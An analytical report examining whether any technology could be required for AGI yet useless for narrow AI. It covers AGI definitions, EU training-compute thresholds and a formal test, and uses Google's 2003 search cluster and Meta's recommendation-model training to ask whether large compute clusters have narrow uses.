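# Is any technology required for AGI yet useless for narrow AI? The test, and the case of large compute clusters

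## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including writing, programming, planning and scientific research. Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Engineers can use much of what they develop for one kind of AI in the other. It is an open question whether AGI requires any technology, hardware or software, that is useless for narrow AI.

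One real narrow use is enough to rule a technology out, and large compute clusters, which are groups of many computers networked to work together, have several as a class. A chess program doesn't need a large cluster, but search engines and other narrow systems ran on them long before anyone trained today's leading AI models, which companies train on clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It is harder to settle whether the very largest clusters still have a narrow use.

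Only a more speculative technology could make the answer yes. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* describes a far more powerful "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has discovered yet and which today's language models lack. Once discovered, it would be an AGI-specific technology if every workable route to AGI needed it and if it improved neither the quality nor the cost of narrow systems such as chess programs and search engines. The second condition is doubtful, since a much better way of learning or reasoning would probably improve something narrow as well.

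### Narrow AI, AGI and general-purpose models

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term "narrow AI" only for systems that perform one task or a few very similar ones. A clear case is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* also uses it as an example. "Narrow" describes the range of a system's tasks, not how well it performs them.

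The term AGI arose from the contrast with systems like that. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces it to 2002 and to two researchers, Ben Goertzel, who wanted a title for a book, and Shane Legg. At the time, each working AI system could do only the one thing its makers had trained it for. The definition of AGI has never been settled. Bengio and colleagues treat AGI as hypothetical and set the bar at human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of a long essay on AI policy, sets a higher bar. Its "full" AGI performs essentially all such tasks at or above the level of top experts, and also learns new skills and applies them in new fields. No human can perform at that level across all these tasks. The chapter's example is a research hospital where one system reads all the incoming patient data, keeps up with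 every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, manages the clinical trials and schedules staff, each as well as the hospital's best specialist would.

The same chapter also counts models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as "weak" AGI, a lower grade that performs tasks at an average human level. It mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. If weak AGI counts, AGI already exists and anyone can look up what its makers needed to build it, whereas any claim about what full AGI requires is a forecast.

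A general-purpose model performs many kinds of task, though not necessarily all of them as well as a person. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, processes text, images and audio, and people use it for work as different as summarising documents and writing code. Such models are not narrow, and whether the best of them count as AGI depends on the definition.

The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is also blurry. The table in Keep the Future Human lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, as narrow AI, next to chess programs and voice assistants. Bengio and colleagues classify AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose, because models that predict the structures of many classes of molecule also help with other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing new peptides (short chains of the units that make up proteins). The difference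 between versions may explain part of the disagreement. The rest comes from how one counts tasks, since a biochemist will see several where an outsider sees one. If a technology were useful to AlphaFold 3 but not to any narrower system, whether it counted as useful for narrow AI would depend on how one classified AlphaFold 3.

### Training, inference and compute

Most modern AI systems learn from examples. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on the data. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained on enough nineteenth-century English Romantic poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when somebody asks an AI system to plan a trip and it produces an itinerary from what it has learned about geography, transport and food.

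For about a decade, most gains in capability came from larger training runs. More recently, developers have also improved models considerably by letting them compute for longer at inference, working through intermediate steps before they answer. A list of what AGI requires therefore has to cover both the hardware that trains a model and the hardware that runs it, which may be different.

This computing is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is a number of FLOP per second. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a language model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training it took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100, a processor common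 in AI data centres, and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or roughly 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. The job would have taken about 42 years on a single H100, or about 15 days on a cluster of a thousand if the work divided among them without loss.

AI developers rely on clusters to train leading models. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and most compute-intensive stage of this training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, or tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designed for AI. Clusters differ in size, chip type and network speed, so showing that one kind is useful for narrow AI does not show that another kind is.

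The European Union uses training compute to help decide which AI models count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which models fall under certain duties in the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose that figure because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A model above a higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to have capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, which brings further duties. A training run of that size would take nearly eight months on the thousand chips in the earlier example.

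The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model below 10²³ FLOP can qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks competently, and a model above it can fall outside the category if it lacks generality. PPC Land quotes a commentary on the guidelines that gives the example of a model that passes the threshold and generates text but is good only at transcribing speech. The example doesn't show how many such models exist. Still, the Commission evidently thought it plausible that a developer would use more than 10²³ FLOP on a narrow task, and wrote its rule so that compute alone would not determine whether a model qualifies.

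### Who asks the question

People discuss the question at the research group AI Impacts and on the online forums LessWrong and the EA Forum, mostly while arguing about something else. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, which came out of a workshop in January 2015, includes the similar question of to what extent significantly new ideas will drive progress towards AGI. Answering that would help but would not be enough, because a new idea might be indispensable to AGI and also improve narrow AI such as spam filters.

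Forecasters care about this question because commercial buyers will pay for any technology that both narrow AI and AGI need, even if they have no interest in AGI. The newsletter *Import AI 459* reports that spending on compute in the United States rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, though these totals do not separate narrow uses from general ones. One possible consequence, described in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, is that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems will exist before anyone has written the software, so many more systems will soon follow the first.

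The question also bears on the debate over whether AGI will arrive suddenly. In that debate, a discontinuity is a single advance that brings as much progress as many years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of computer chess, where ratings jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of earlier progress. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology; AI Impacts had verified around five. One argument for expecting a jump with AGI is that its precursors might be useless, as half a word processor is useless for writing a letter. An AGI-specific technology would fit that description, since nobody would have funded cruder versions of it for narrow products. AI Impacts finds the arguments for a large jump unconvincing, partly because the prospect of a big gain should attract investment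 well beforehand, but it regards the matter as open.

A third group wants to stop AGI and leave narrow AI alone. They would like to find an AGI-specific technology because they could restrict it with little harm to anyone else. A reader's comment on the essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* expresses the hope behind this position, that safe narrow systems could provide nearly every specific benefit people expect of AGI, from regenerative medicine to better responses to climate change. The proposals in *Keep the Future Human* include an international agency that would agree on computation limits with the signatory countries and could lower them as algorithms improved. Such limits would restrict computation, which narrow AI also uses, at least in smaller amounts.

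### AI in December 2026

The question was easier to pose ten years ago, when nearly all the AI that worked was narrow. Translation, speech recognition, image labelling and game playing each had their own systems, and AGI was a distant ambition of a small number of researchers. One could imagine listing the technologies for narrow AI and those for AGI, then looking for any that appeared only on the AGI list.

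General-purpose models now do much of what those separate systems did, and much that none of them could. They have also improved quickly this year. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics they have gone from gold-medal scores on olympiad problems to solving problems that had been open for decades.

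The question therefore recognizes only narrow AI and AGI, but the industry has at least one more category, large general-purpose models that are not AGI on stricter definitions. A technology that helps only these models is useless to a chess program, yet it is already earning money. General-purpose models can also become narrow products. In an example close to one from Bengio and colleagues, a developer trains such a model further on a large collection of X-ray images, and a hospital might then use the result only for radiology. To answer the question, someone has to decide whether the cluster that trained the original model also served narrow AI. In 2016 hardly anyone had to decide this, because the radiology program would have had its own training run.

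## How to test whether a technology is needed only for AGI

The first step in testing a technology is to define AGI and decide which systems count as narrow. People who define these terms differently can agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the answer. The next step is to ask whether anyone could feasibly build AGI without the technology, and whether any narrow system would gain from it. The last step is to compare quantities, because a narrow system may gain from a small amount of something that AGI needs in large amounts.

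### Fixing a definition of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and recommended defining it by what a system can do, not by how it works inside. The result of the test depends heavily on this choice. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", for example, is a computer that literally has a mind. If AGI meant that, whatever gives a machine a mind would be necessary for AGI by definition, and it might well be useless for narrow AI such as a spam filter. The answer to this report's question would then be yes, but only because of how AGI was defined.

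The earliest definition has a milder form of the same problem. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) credits the first use of the term to Mark Gubrud in 1997, several years before Goertzel and Legg took it up. Gubrud's AGI had to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, so it would need hardware of a certain complexity whether or not that helped with any task. A definition based on capability doesn't mention any technology, so anyone who says that AGI needs a particular one has to show that other ways of reaching the capability don't work.

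Capability definitions still differ over which tasks count. One of the five tests for AGI proposed by the psychologist Gary Marcus is cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would require a robot body. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks. Robot arms would not be AGI-specific under either definition, since factories use them for narrow jobs. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also requires a high degree of autonomy, which Morris and colleagues treat separately.

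Definitions also differ over whom the system has to match. Morris and colleagues compare it with people who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Drafting a contract better than most adults is much easier than drafting one better than most lawyers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases the comparison on a psychological theory of human abilities and scores it from 0% to 100%, with only 100% counting as AGI. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires the system to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. At the other extreme, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that year were already AGI. Their definition requires few technologies, and companies already sell products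 based on all of them.

A workable middle position is the level that Morris and colleagues call "Competent AGI". A system reaches it by performing at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They think this level fits many earlier definitions best, though they don't say what share of tasks counts as "most".

### Three senses of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in its purpose, its range of abilities or its use. Purpose is what the maker intends. EU law has a similar concept, "intended purpose", which the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes as the use the provider has in mind, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Range is what the system could do if asked, and use is what people actually ask it to do.

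Suppose a company builds a large language model into its search engine to write short answers above the list of links. The model is narrow by purpose, since the company intends it to answer search queries, but not by range, because it can also write code, translate a letter or plan a holiday. Whether it is narrow by use depends on whether people mostly ask about things like opening hours or also request essays and computer programs, which only the company's logs could show.

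Whether the hardware that trained this model counts as useful for narrow AI depends on whether "narrow" refers to range, purpose or use. A system with a narrow range, such as a chess program, is nearly always narrow in purpose and use as well, so a technology that improves chess programs is useful for narrow AI in all three senses. A technology that improves only large language models assigned to a single job is useful for narrow AI by purpose, perhaps by use, but not by range. Defining narrow AI by range therefore gives the best chance of finding a technology that only AGI needs. If a technology helps a system of narrow range, it can't be AGI-specific in any of the three senses.

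Morris and colleagues classify AI systems by generality and performance. They use only two levels of generality. Narrow systems perform a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general systems perform a wide range of non-physical tasks. Their classifications of specific systems are approximate and date from September 2023, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since then.

| Performance level | Minimum standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
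|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| Competent | Median skilled adult | Siri, IBM's Watson, leading language models on some tasks | None |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | None |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
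| Superhuman | Better than all people | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

Morris and colleagues put leading language models in both columns of their table, as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple code, but only as emerging AGI overall. Someone could therefore use the table to argue either that better language-model training helps narrow AI or that it doesn't.

Other researchers think two degrees of generality are too few. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) inserts a "Broad" column between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use five levels of generality, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes their scale as a response to the all-or-nothing treatment in Morris and colleagues. A finer scale describes real systems better, but it still needs a cut-off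 between narrow and general. A technology that first becomes useful at the third of five levels is useless for narrow AI if "narrow" means the bottom two levels, but useful if it means the bottom three.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, shows how the answer can also depend on which part of a system one classifies. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that starts with no information about a game except its rules. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore promising lines of play and pick a move. The program plays both sides of a game this way, and training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the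 search's choices and its estimate closer to the actual result.

Silver and colleagues applied this method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three, except for the amount of random noise that makes the program try unfamiliar moves. But they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

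Each trained copy of AlphaZero is clearly narrow, but the algorithm is harder to classify. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes narrow AI as AI that people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure when the context or task changes slightly. The shogi network fits that description, but the algorithm needs only the rules of a new game and another training run to learn it. Silver and colleagues call the algorithm general-purpose, but three board games are a small family of tasks, and Morris and colleagues list AlphaZero as narrow.

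AlphaZero matters for the test because a method designed for generality improved a narrow product. In 100 games against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, it won 28 and drew 72. The experiment also shows the difference between needing a technology and gaining from it. Stockfish already played far above human level on a single machine, so good computer chess doesn't need a cluster. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate its training games and became stronger than Stockfish within four hours. A chess program could therefore gain from a cluster without needing one, and the uselessness condition depends on whether there is a gain.

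### Where the European Commission draws the line

The European Commission drew a similar line in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Its criterion for a general-purpose model is 10²³ FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission used training compute because it is usually proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure reflects both the model's size and the amount of data. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality. It added the condition on outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

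According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the draft guidelines set a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ FLOP because it decided that the smaller models among its examples, which academic and non-profit groups had trained only for research, did not represent the models the law should cover.

The Commission also describes several hypothetical models that it would exclude even though each took 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is ten times the threshold, or about 24 days of computing on the thousand-chip cluster in the earlier example. A model that plays chess or video games, or simulates the weather or another physical system, fails the criterion if it produces none of the listed outputs. Models for reading text aloud, increasing the resolution of images, filling in damaged images, generating music and making sound effects meet the criterion, but the Commission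 excludes them, like the earlier transcription model, if they can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently. It therefore uses compute and outputs as a first filter, then classifies models by their range of abilities. Because the examples are hypothetical, they aren't evidence that anyone has used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a chess program.

The threshold does not appear to have changed since. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown still gave the figure as 10²³ FLOP that July. (The firm dates the guidelines to 2026, but the European Commission published them on 18 July 2025.) The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated on 21 October 2026, mentions no new threshold.

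### The two conditions

With both terms fixed, one can state the conditions exactly. Call the technology X.

The **necessity condition** holds if at least one feasible design for AGI exists and every feasible design uses X. "Feasible" has to include a budget and a deadline, such as a trillion dollars and the year 2040. Otherwise, a design that would take a thousand years to run would show that fast chips are unnecessary. Without the requirement that at least one feasible design exists, every technology would count as necessary if nobody could build AGI, because there would be no feasible design that lacks it.

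The **uselessness condition** has a strict and a graded version. Let *g*ᵢ(*q*) be what narrow application *i* gains from a quantity *q* of X, in dollars, before paying for it. The gain is relative to the best alternative without X, so a spam filter gains nothing from a supercomputer if an ordinary server would do the job equally well. Let *c*(*q*) be the cost of that quantity, and let *Q* be the quantity AGI needs.

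- Strict version: *g*ᵢ(*q*) = 0 for every narrow application *i* and every quantity *q*.
- Graded version: *g*ᵢ(*Q*) < *c*(*Q*) for every narrow application *i*.

The strict version disqualifies X if even one narrow system gains a dollar from it. The graded version allows small gains, as long as no narrow application gains enough to justify buying as much of X as AGI needs. If AGI needed a billion-dollar machine from which weather forecasters would gain only ten million dollars, the machine would fail the strict version but pass the graded one.

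Whether X meets both conditions also depends on how broadly it is described. AGI surely needs computer hardware of some kind, but so does every narrow system. A particular arrangement of 400,000 chips in one building might be of no use to any narrow system, but AGI is unlikely to need exactly that arrangement. Broad descriptions tend to satisfy the necessity condition and fail the uselessness condition, and very specific descriptions do the reverse. A candidate has to meet both conditions under the same description. For example, one cannot argue that AGI needs "a new learning algorithm" and then show only that one particular algorithm has no narrow use.

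### Testing necessity: the example of chess

Calling a technology necessary means claiming that no other route exists, and people have often been wrong about that in AI. Chess is the best-known example. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone, and that a program that did so would have general intelligence.

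Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else, which showed that playing excellent chess doesn't require general intelligence. Silver and colleagues describe it as one of a family of programs that combine two techniques. It scored positions using features that human experts had designed by hand, such as the safety of the king, and it searched quickly through a vast number of possible continuations, skipping those it could prove were no better than a line it had already found. Neither technique required anything like a human grandmaster's understanding.

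Many specialists also thought that this style of search, known as alpha-beta, was inherently superior for chess. AlphaZero later overturned that belief by winning a match against Stockfish with a different kind of search and no handcrafted chess knowledge. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay on LessWrong, adds the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and driving to the list of tasks that machines learned to do without general intelligence. In a related example that concerns AGI more directly, Morris and colleagues cite transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, as evidence that AGI need not work like a brain, since transformers perform well without learning as humans do.

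The record is a reason to distrust claims that a technology is necessary, but chess and driving are poor stand-ins for AGI because narrow tasks are more likely to allow shortcuts. Deep Blue's features for judging king safety were useless for medicine or law, which didn't matter because it only had to play chess. A system that must do nearly everything can't rely on that kind of shortcut, so there may be fewer ways to build one. Those ways would also be harder to count. Even building the first AGI would show only that its set of technologies was sufficient, and researchers might find a different set a few years later.

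### Testing uselessness: the argument from single tasks

There is a short argument that no technology can be both required for AGI and useless for narrow AI. If we define AGI by the tasks it can perform, a system that lacks a required technology must fall short on at least one of those tasks. Engineers could then build a system for that task alone, and it would perform better with the technology than without it, so the technology would be useful for narrow AI.

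Suppose, for example, that AGI needs much better long-term memory, because systems without it lose track of projects that last for months. A company could put the same memory into a program that only manages building sites. The argument doesn't depend on knowing which technology AGI needs, so it applies even to technologies nobody has thought of yet. It is the main reason to expect that no technology is required for AGI yet useless for narrow AI.

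The argument can still fail if the technology costs more than any single task is worth, or if it is valuable only when one system combines many tasks.

#### A cost too high for one task

Suppose a technology costs $10 billion and adds $0.6 billion of value to each application that uses it. A company with one narrow application would lose $9.4 billion by buying it. A company would need at least 17 applications, worth a combined $10.2 billion in added value, to recover the cost. An AGI that did thousands of jobs would recover it many times over. The technology passes the graded version of the uselessness condition, which considers narrow applications one at a time, but fails the strict version.

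It is doubtful how much this exception is worth in practice, because 17 narrow applications can share a cost even if 17 different companies own them. Software is especially easy to share, since a copy costs almost nothing and every user can run it at once. Hardware is harder to share because two users can't have the same chip at the same moment, but they can take turns. If each application needed the whole machine for three weeks a year, 17 of them would fit into 51 weeks, and a cloud company could buy the machine and rent it out. To allow for sharing, one would have to add up the gains of all narrow applications and compare the total with the cost:

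*g*₁(*Q*) + *g*₂(*Q*) + *g*₃(*Q*) + … < *c*(*Q*)

This pooled version of the test is much harder to pass. A technology would pass only if all the world's narrow applications together couldn't pay for it, or if something prevented them from sharing it, such as secrecy or the need to use the machine all year round.

Cost also changes over time. If the price of the $10 billion technology halved every two years, it would fall to about $0.3 billion in ten years, and a single application would justify it. A technology can therefore stop being AGI-specific in the graded sense without any change in what it does.

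#### Value that appears only in combination

The other exception comes from a gap in the argument. For each task, some specialised system might be able to perform it without the technology, even if no single system could perform all the tasks without it. No individual task would then require the technology, but AGI would need it to combine them all in one system.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* has a toy model that shows how a technology could be needed for AGI but useless for narrow AI. It rates a system's social, spatial and scientific intelligence from 0 to 100 and multiplies the three ratings to get its overall power. A specialist rated 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, as does one rated 5, 100 and 5. The essay supposes that different kinds of intelligence are hard to join, so that combining these two specialists in one system yields only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205,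 which is less than either has alone. A technology that joined them without loss would yield 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000, twenty times that of either specialist. Somebody who wanted only one specialist would have nothing to join and so no use for the technology.

The numbers are invented, and the model does not show that such a technology exists or that AGI would require it. One reader of the essay noted that a good method already exists for combining several predictors of the same kind. The author replied that the hard part is connecting systems from different areas, such as one that handles social situations and one that predicts the stock market. A technology that solved only this problem would be a reasonable candidate for one needed only for AGI.

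But a single task often needs several abilities, so combining abilities is different from combining tasks. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties, two of which, problem solving and social cognition, combine others such as memory and reasoning. A program that only handles customer complaints has to read the message, remember the customer's history, judge how angry the person is and decide what to offer. A self-driving car has to recognise a cyclist, predict where the cyclist will go and plan a path. A technology that made it easier to combine abilities in one system would probably help both of these narrow systems.

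Transfer between tasks, in which practice at one improves performance at another, has a similar weakness as an exception. If it improves any particular task, it is useful for narrow AI. AlphaZero had no transfer between its games, and somebody who wanted only a shogi program might not have missed it. But if a new technique let a network play better shogi after training on Go and chess, the maker of the shogi program would train on all three games and sell only the result for shogi. Transfer is an exception only if it saves money across many tasks without improving any one of them, and in that case it is another form of the cost exception.

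A stronger candidate is the ability to learn new skills. Morris and colleagues regard it as essential to AGI because nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. No matter how large a collection of specialists is, it would fail at a task that none of them covered. The argument from single tasks seems not to work here, because a system that was good at learning any new skill would hardly be narrow, even if "learn any new skill" can be described as a single task.

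Even so, the technology behind the skill would probably have narrow uses. Another reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that the nearest thing to a module for general intelligence might be one for acquiring skills, which would produce specialised modules for particular domains without being generally intelligent itself. A company that sells specialised systems would want such a module. A warehouse operator would also pay for a sorting robot that learned to handle a new kind of package in an hour instead of a month. For the uselessness condition to hold, the technology would have to help with learning across very different domains while making no difference to learning within one. This is possible, but it is a much more specific claim than that AGI must be able to learn.

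### Comparing quantities

If a technology has some narrow use, we still have to ask whether narrow systems would benefit from as much of it as AGI needs. Comparing total gain with total cost can be misleading. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $0.4 billion and makes a company's advertising worth $5 billion more. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $4 billion and adds the same $5 billion, because the advertising model can't use the other chips. The larger cluster brings in more than it costs, so it fails the graded version of the uselessness condition, but no sensible advertiser would buy the extra 90,000 chips.

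It is better to compare the additional gain with the additional cost. If *n*, the largest quantity that any narrow application would choose to buy, is smaller than *Q*, the quantity AGI needs, then only AGI needs the amount between them. In that case, the technology itself is not AGI-specific, but a sufficiently large quantity of it may be. If *n* is at least as large as *Q*, no such amount exists.

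## Large clusters built for search engines, advertising and other narrow uses

Recommendation and advertising systems are a better example of a narrow use for large clusters than web search, the one usually given. Companies train these systems on the same kind of closely connected chips that they use for language models. Google was already running its search engine on more than 15,000 computers in 2003, but that kind of cluster would be nearly useless for training a large AI model.

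### Google's search cluster in 2003

In *Web Search for a Planet* (2003), Google engineers Barroso, Dean and Hölzle described how the company's search engine worked at the time. Google had combined ordinary PCs into several clusters around the world, each with a few thousand machines. The system sent each query to a nearby cluster, which did all the remaining work.

A web server in that cluster first passed the query to the index servers. These held an inverted index, which lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. The index took up many terabytes, so Google divided it into pieces called shards, each covering a random subset of the documents. For the query "chess openings", one machine per shard would find the documents in its shard that contained both words and give each a relevance score, which determined the order of the results. Google had also split its copies of the web pages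 among document servers, which then fetched each result's title and a short extract. Other machines checked the spelling and chose advertisements.

An average Google query read hundreds of megabytes of data and took tens of billions of processor cycles. Many of Google's processors ran at about one billion cycles per second, so even a query of ten billion cycles would have kept one busy for ten seconds. A thousand such queries per second would have occupied 10,000 processors, and at peak times Google received thousands per second. Google needed a cluster both to answer each person quickly and to serve everyone at once.

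Barroso and colleagues give a price of $278,000 for a comparable rack of 88 servers in late 2002. At that rate, 15,000 servers would have cost about $47 million. Google bought its machines to run a commercial search engine, so clusters of this type and size fail both the strict and graded versions of the uselessness condition. The ranking was narrow AI, and it depended on looking up words, which was much of the work but hardly counts as AI by itself. Google overhauled its search infrastructure in 2010, according to lecture slides by Krzyzanowski (2022), but its use of the older design in 2003 still shows that a narrow system can gain from a large cluster.

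### Loosely and tightly linked machines

The main weakness of the search example is that search splits into jobs that hardly depend on each other. An index server can work without the other servers' results, and one person's query doesn't affect the next person's. Barroso and colleagues could therefore make searches faster almost in proportion to the number of machines.

It also meant that a slow network was good enough. Each PC had a connection of 100 megabits per second to a switch that it shared with up to 39 others, and the switch had only one or two gigabit connections to the rest of the cluster. If all 40 machines had sent data out at full speed, they would have produced four gigabits per second, two or four times what those connections could carry. This saved Google a lot of money. The $278,000 rack contained 176 processors, while a high-end server with eight processors of the same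 speed cost about $758,000. Much of the difference paid for fast internal connections and extra reliability, neither of which search needed.

Training a large model is different because the chips have to communicate at every step. They divide up a batch of examples, and each computes how the parameters should change to fit its own share. The chips have to combine these changes before the next step, or their copies of the model will no longer match. If the model is too big for one chip, they also have to exchange parameters or intermediate results during a step.

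Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and each chip has to send two bytes per parameter, or 20 gigabytes, at every training step. At 100 megabits per second, each transfer takes about 27 minutes, so the transfers in a run of 100,000 steps would take five years. At 200 gigabits per second, which Meta was providing to each of its chips by 2021, each transfer takes 0.8 seconds and the transfers for the whole run take about 22 hours.

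So the search example shows that narrow AI can use many machines, but not that it can use many tightly linked accelerators (chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, that do neural network arithmetic quickly). AlphaZero doesn't show this either. It played practice games on 5,000 TPUs, but those games were nearly independent of one another, and DeepMind needed only 64 newer TPUs to train the network.

### Why recommendation models need linked chips

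A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos, products or advertisements to show someone. It uses a model to predict how the person will respond, such as how likely they are to click on an ad. Mudigere, Hao and colleagues wrote in *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (2021) that these models placed more demand on Meta's data centre infrastructure than any other AI application.

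These models need many chips mainly because they keep a separate list of numbers for each user, page or ad. A neural network can't calculate with a name, so the model uses these lists instead. It stores them as rows in embedding tables, and training adjusts the numbers. If Anna sees an ad for running shoes, the model looks up the rows for Anna, the ad and the pages she has liked. It then combines these rows and feeds them into a neural network, which estimates the probability that she will click.

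The largest model that Mudigere and colleagues tested had 12 trillion parameters, nearly all of them in a few tables with about 10 billion rows and 256 numbers per row. One such table contains about 2.56 trillion numbers, or about 10 terabytes at four bytes each. It would have filled the memory of 256 of the GPUs in their cluster, which were Nvidia A100s with 40 gigabytes each.

Training the whole model in the simplest way would have taken 96 terabytes of memory, because the training method stores an extra number for every parameter. Mudigere and colleagues reduced this to about 24 terabytes by storing each parameter in two bytes and keeping only one extra number per row of parameters. The model then just fitted on 128 GPUs and their servers, mostly in the servers' ordinary memory.

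They divided the large tables among the chips by table, by row or by column, and copied only small tables to every chip. The chip that processes Anna's example therefore lacks most of the rows it needs. In simplified form, each training step works like this:

1. Each chip takes a share of the examples, such as 512, and asks the other chips for the rows it needs.
2. The chips that store those rows look them up and send back the results.
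3. Each chip runs its copy of the neural network on its examples and compares the predictions with what people actually did.
4. The chips send corrections to wherever the rows are stored. They also average their corrections to the neural network, so that all the copies stay the same.

In the second step every chip exchanges data with every other chip, and much of the remaining calculation has to wait for the rows. Slow links therefore hold up the whole cluster, as Meta found with Zion, an earlier system it introduced in 2019. Zion had powerful GPUs, but they communicated through the servers' main processors and the data centre's shared network. Meta's engineers found it very difficult to spread training over several Zion servers.

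Its successor, ZionEX, gave each GPU its own 200-gigabit-per-second connection on a separate network. That is 2,000 times the speed of the connections in Google's 2003 cluster, although networks of every kind had become faster in the meantime. With 128 GPUs, ZionEX trained a model of 793 billion parameters 40 times as fast as Meta's older system, which used ordinary processors and could not grow further without making the model less accurate. Part of the speed-up came from the GPUs and new software. The trouble with Zion is more direct evidence that the connections mattered, because Zion already had GPUs.

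### From 128 chips to several thousand

A cluster of 128 chips is small by current standards. Mudigere and colleagues designed ZionEX to connect thousands of servers but tested it on 16. Even at that size, going from 8 chips to 128, a 16-fold increase, made training only about 8 times as fast for one model and 12 times as fast for another.

The largest model, with 12 trillion parameters, also needed less arithmetic than its size suggests. Each example used only a tiny fraction of the rows, so the model needed about 5 million arithmetic operations per example, while the model with 793 billion parameters needed 638 million. Recommendation models of this generation required a lot of memory and communication but not much arithmetic, and more arithmetic didn't improve them much.

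A newer design changed that. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024) treated a person's history of likes, skips and completed videos somewhat as a language model treats a sequence of words. Their largest model had 1.5 trillion parameters, and Meta deployed models of this kind. In live tests, the new ranking model improved the main measure of user engagement by 12.4%. The researchers used 64 to 256 Nvidia H100 chips at a time for smaller experiments comparing designs. Over a year of continuous training, the total compute for their largest models was close to the amount used to train the language models GPT-3 and Llama 2.

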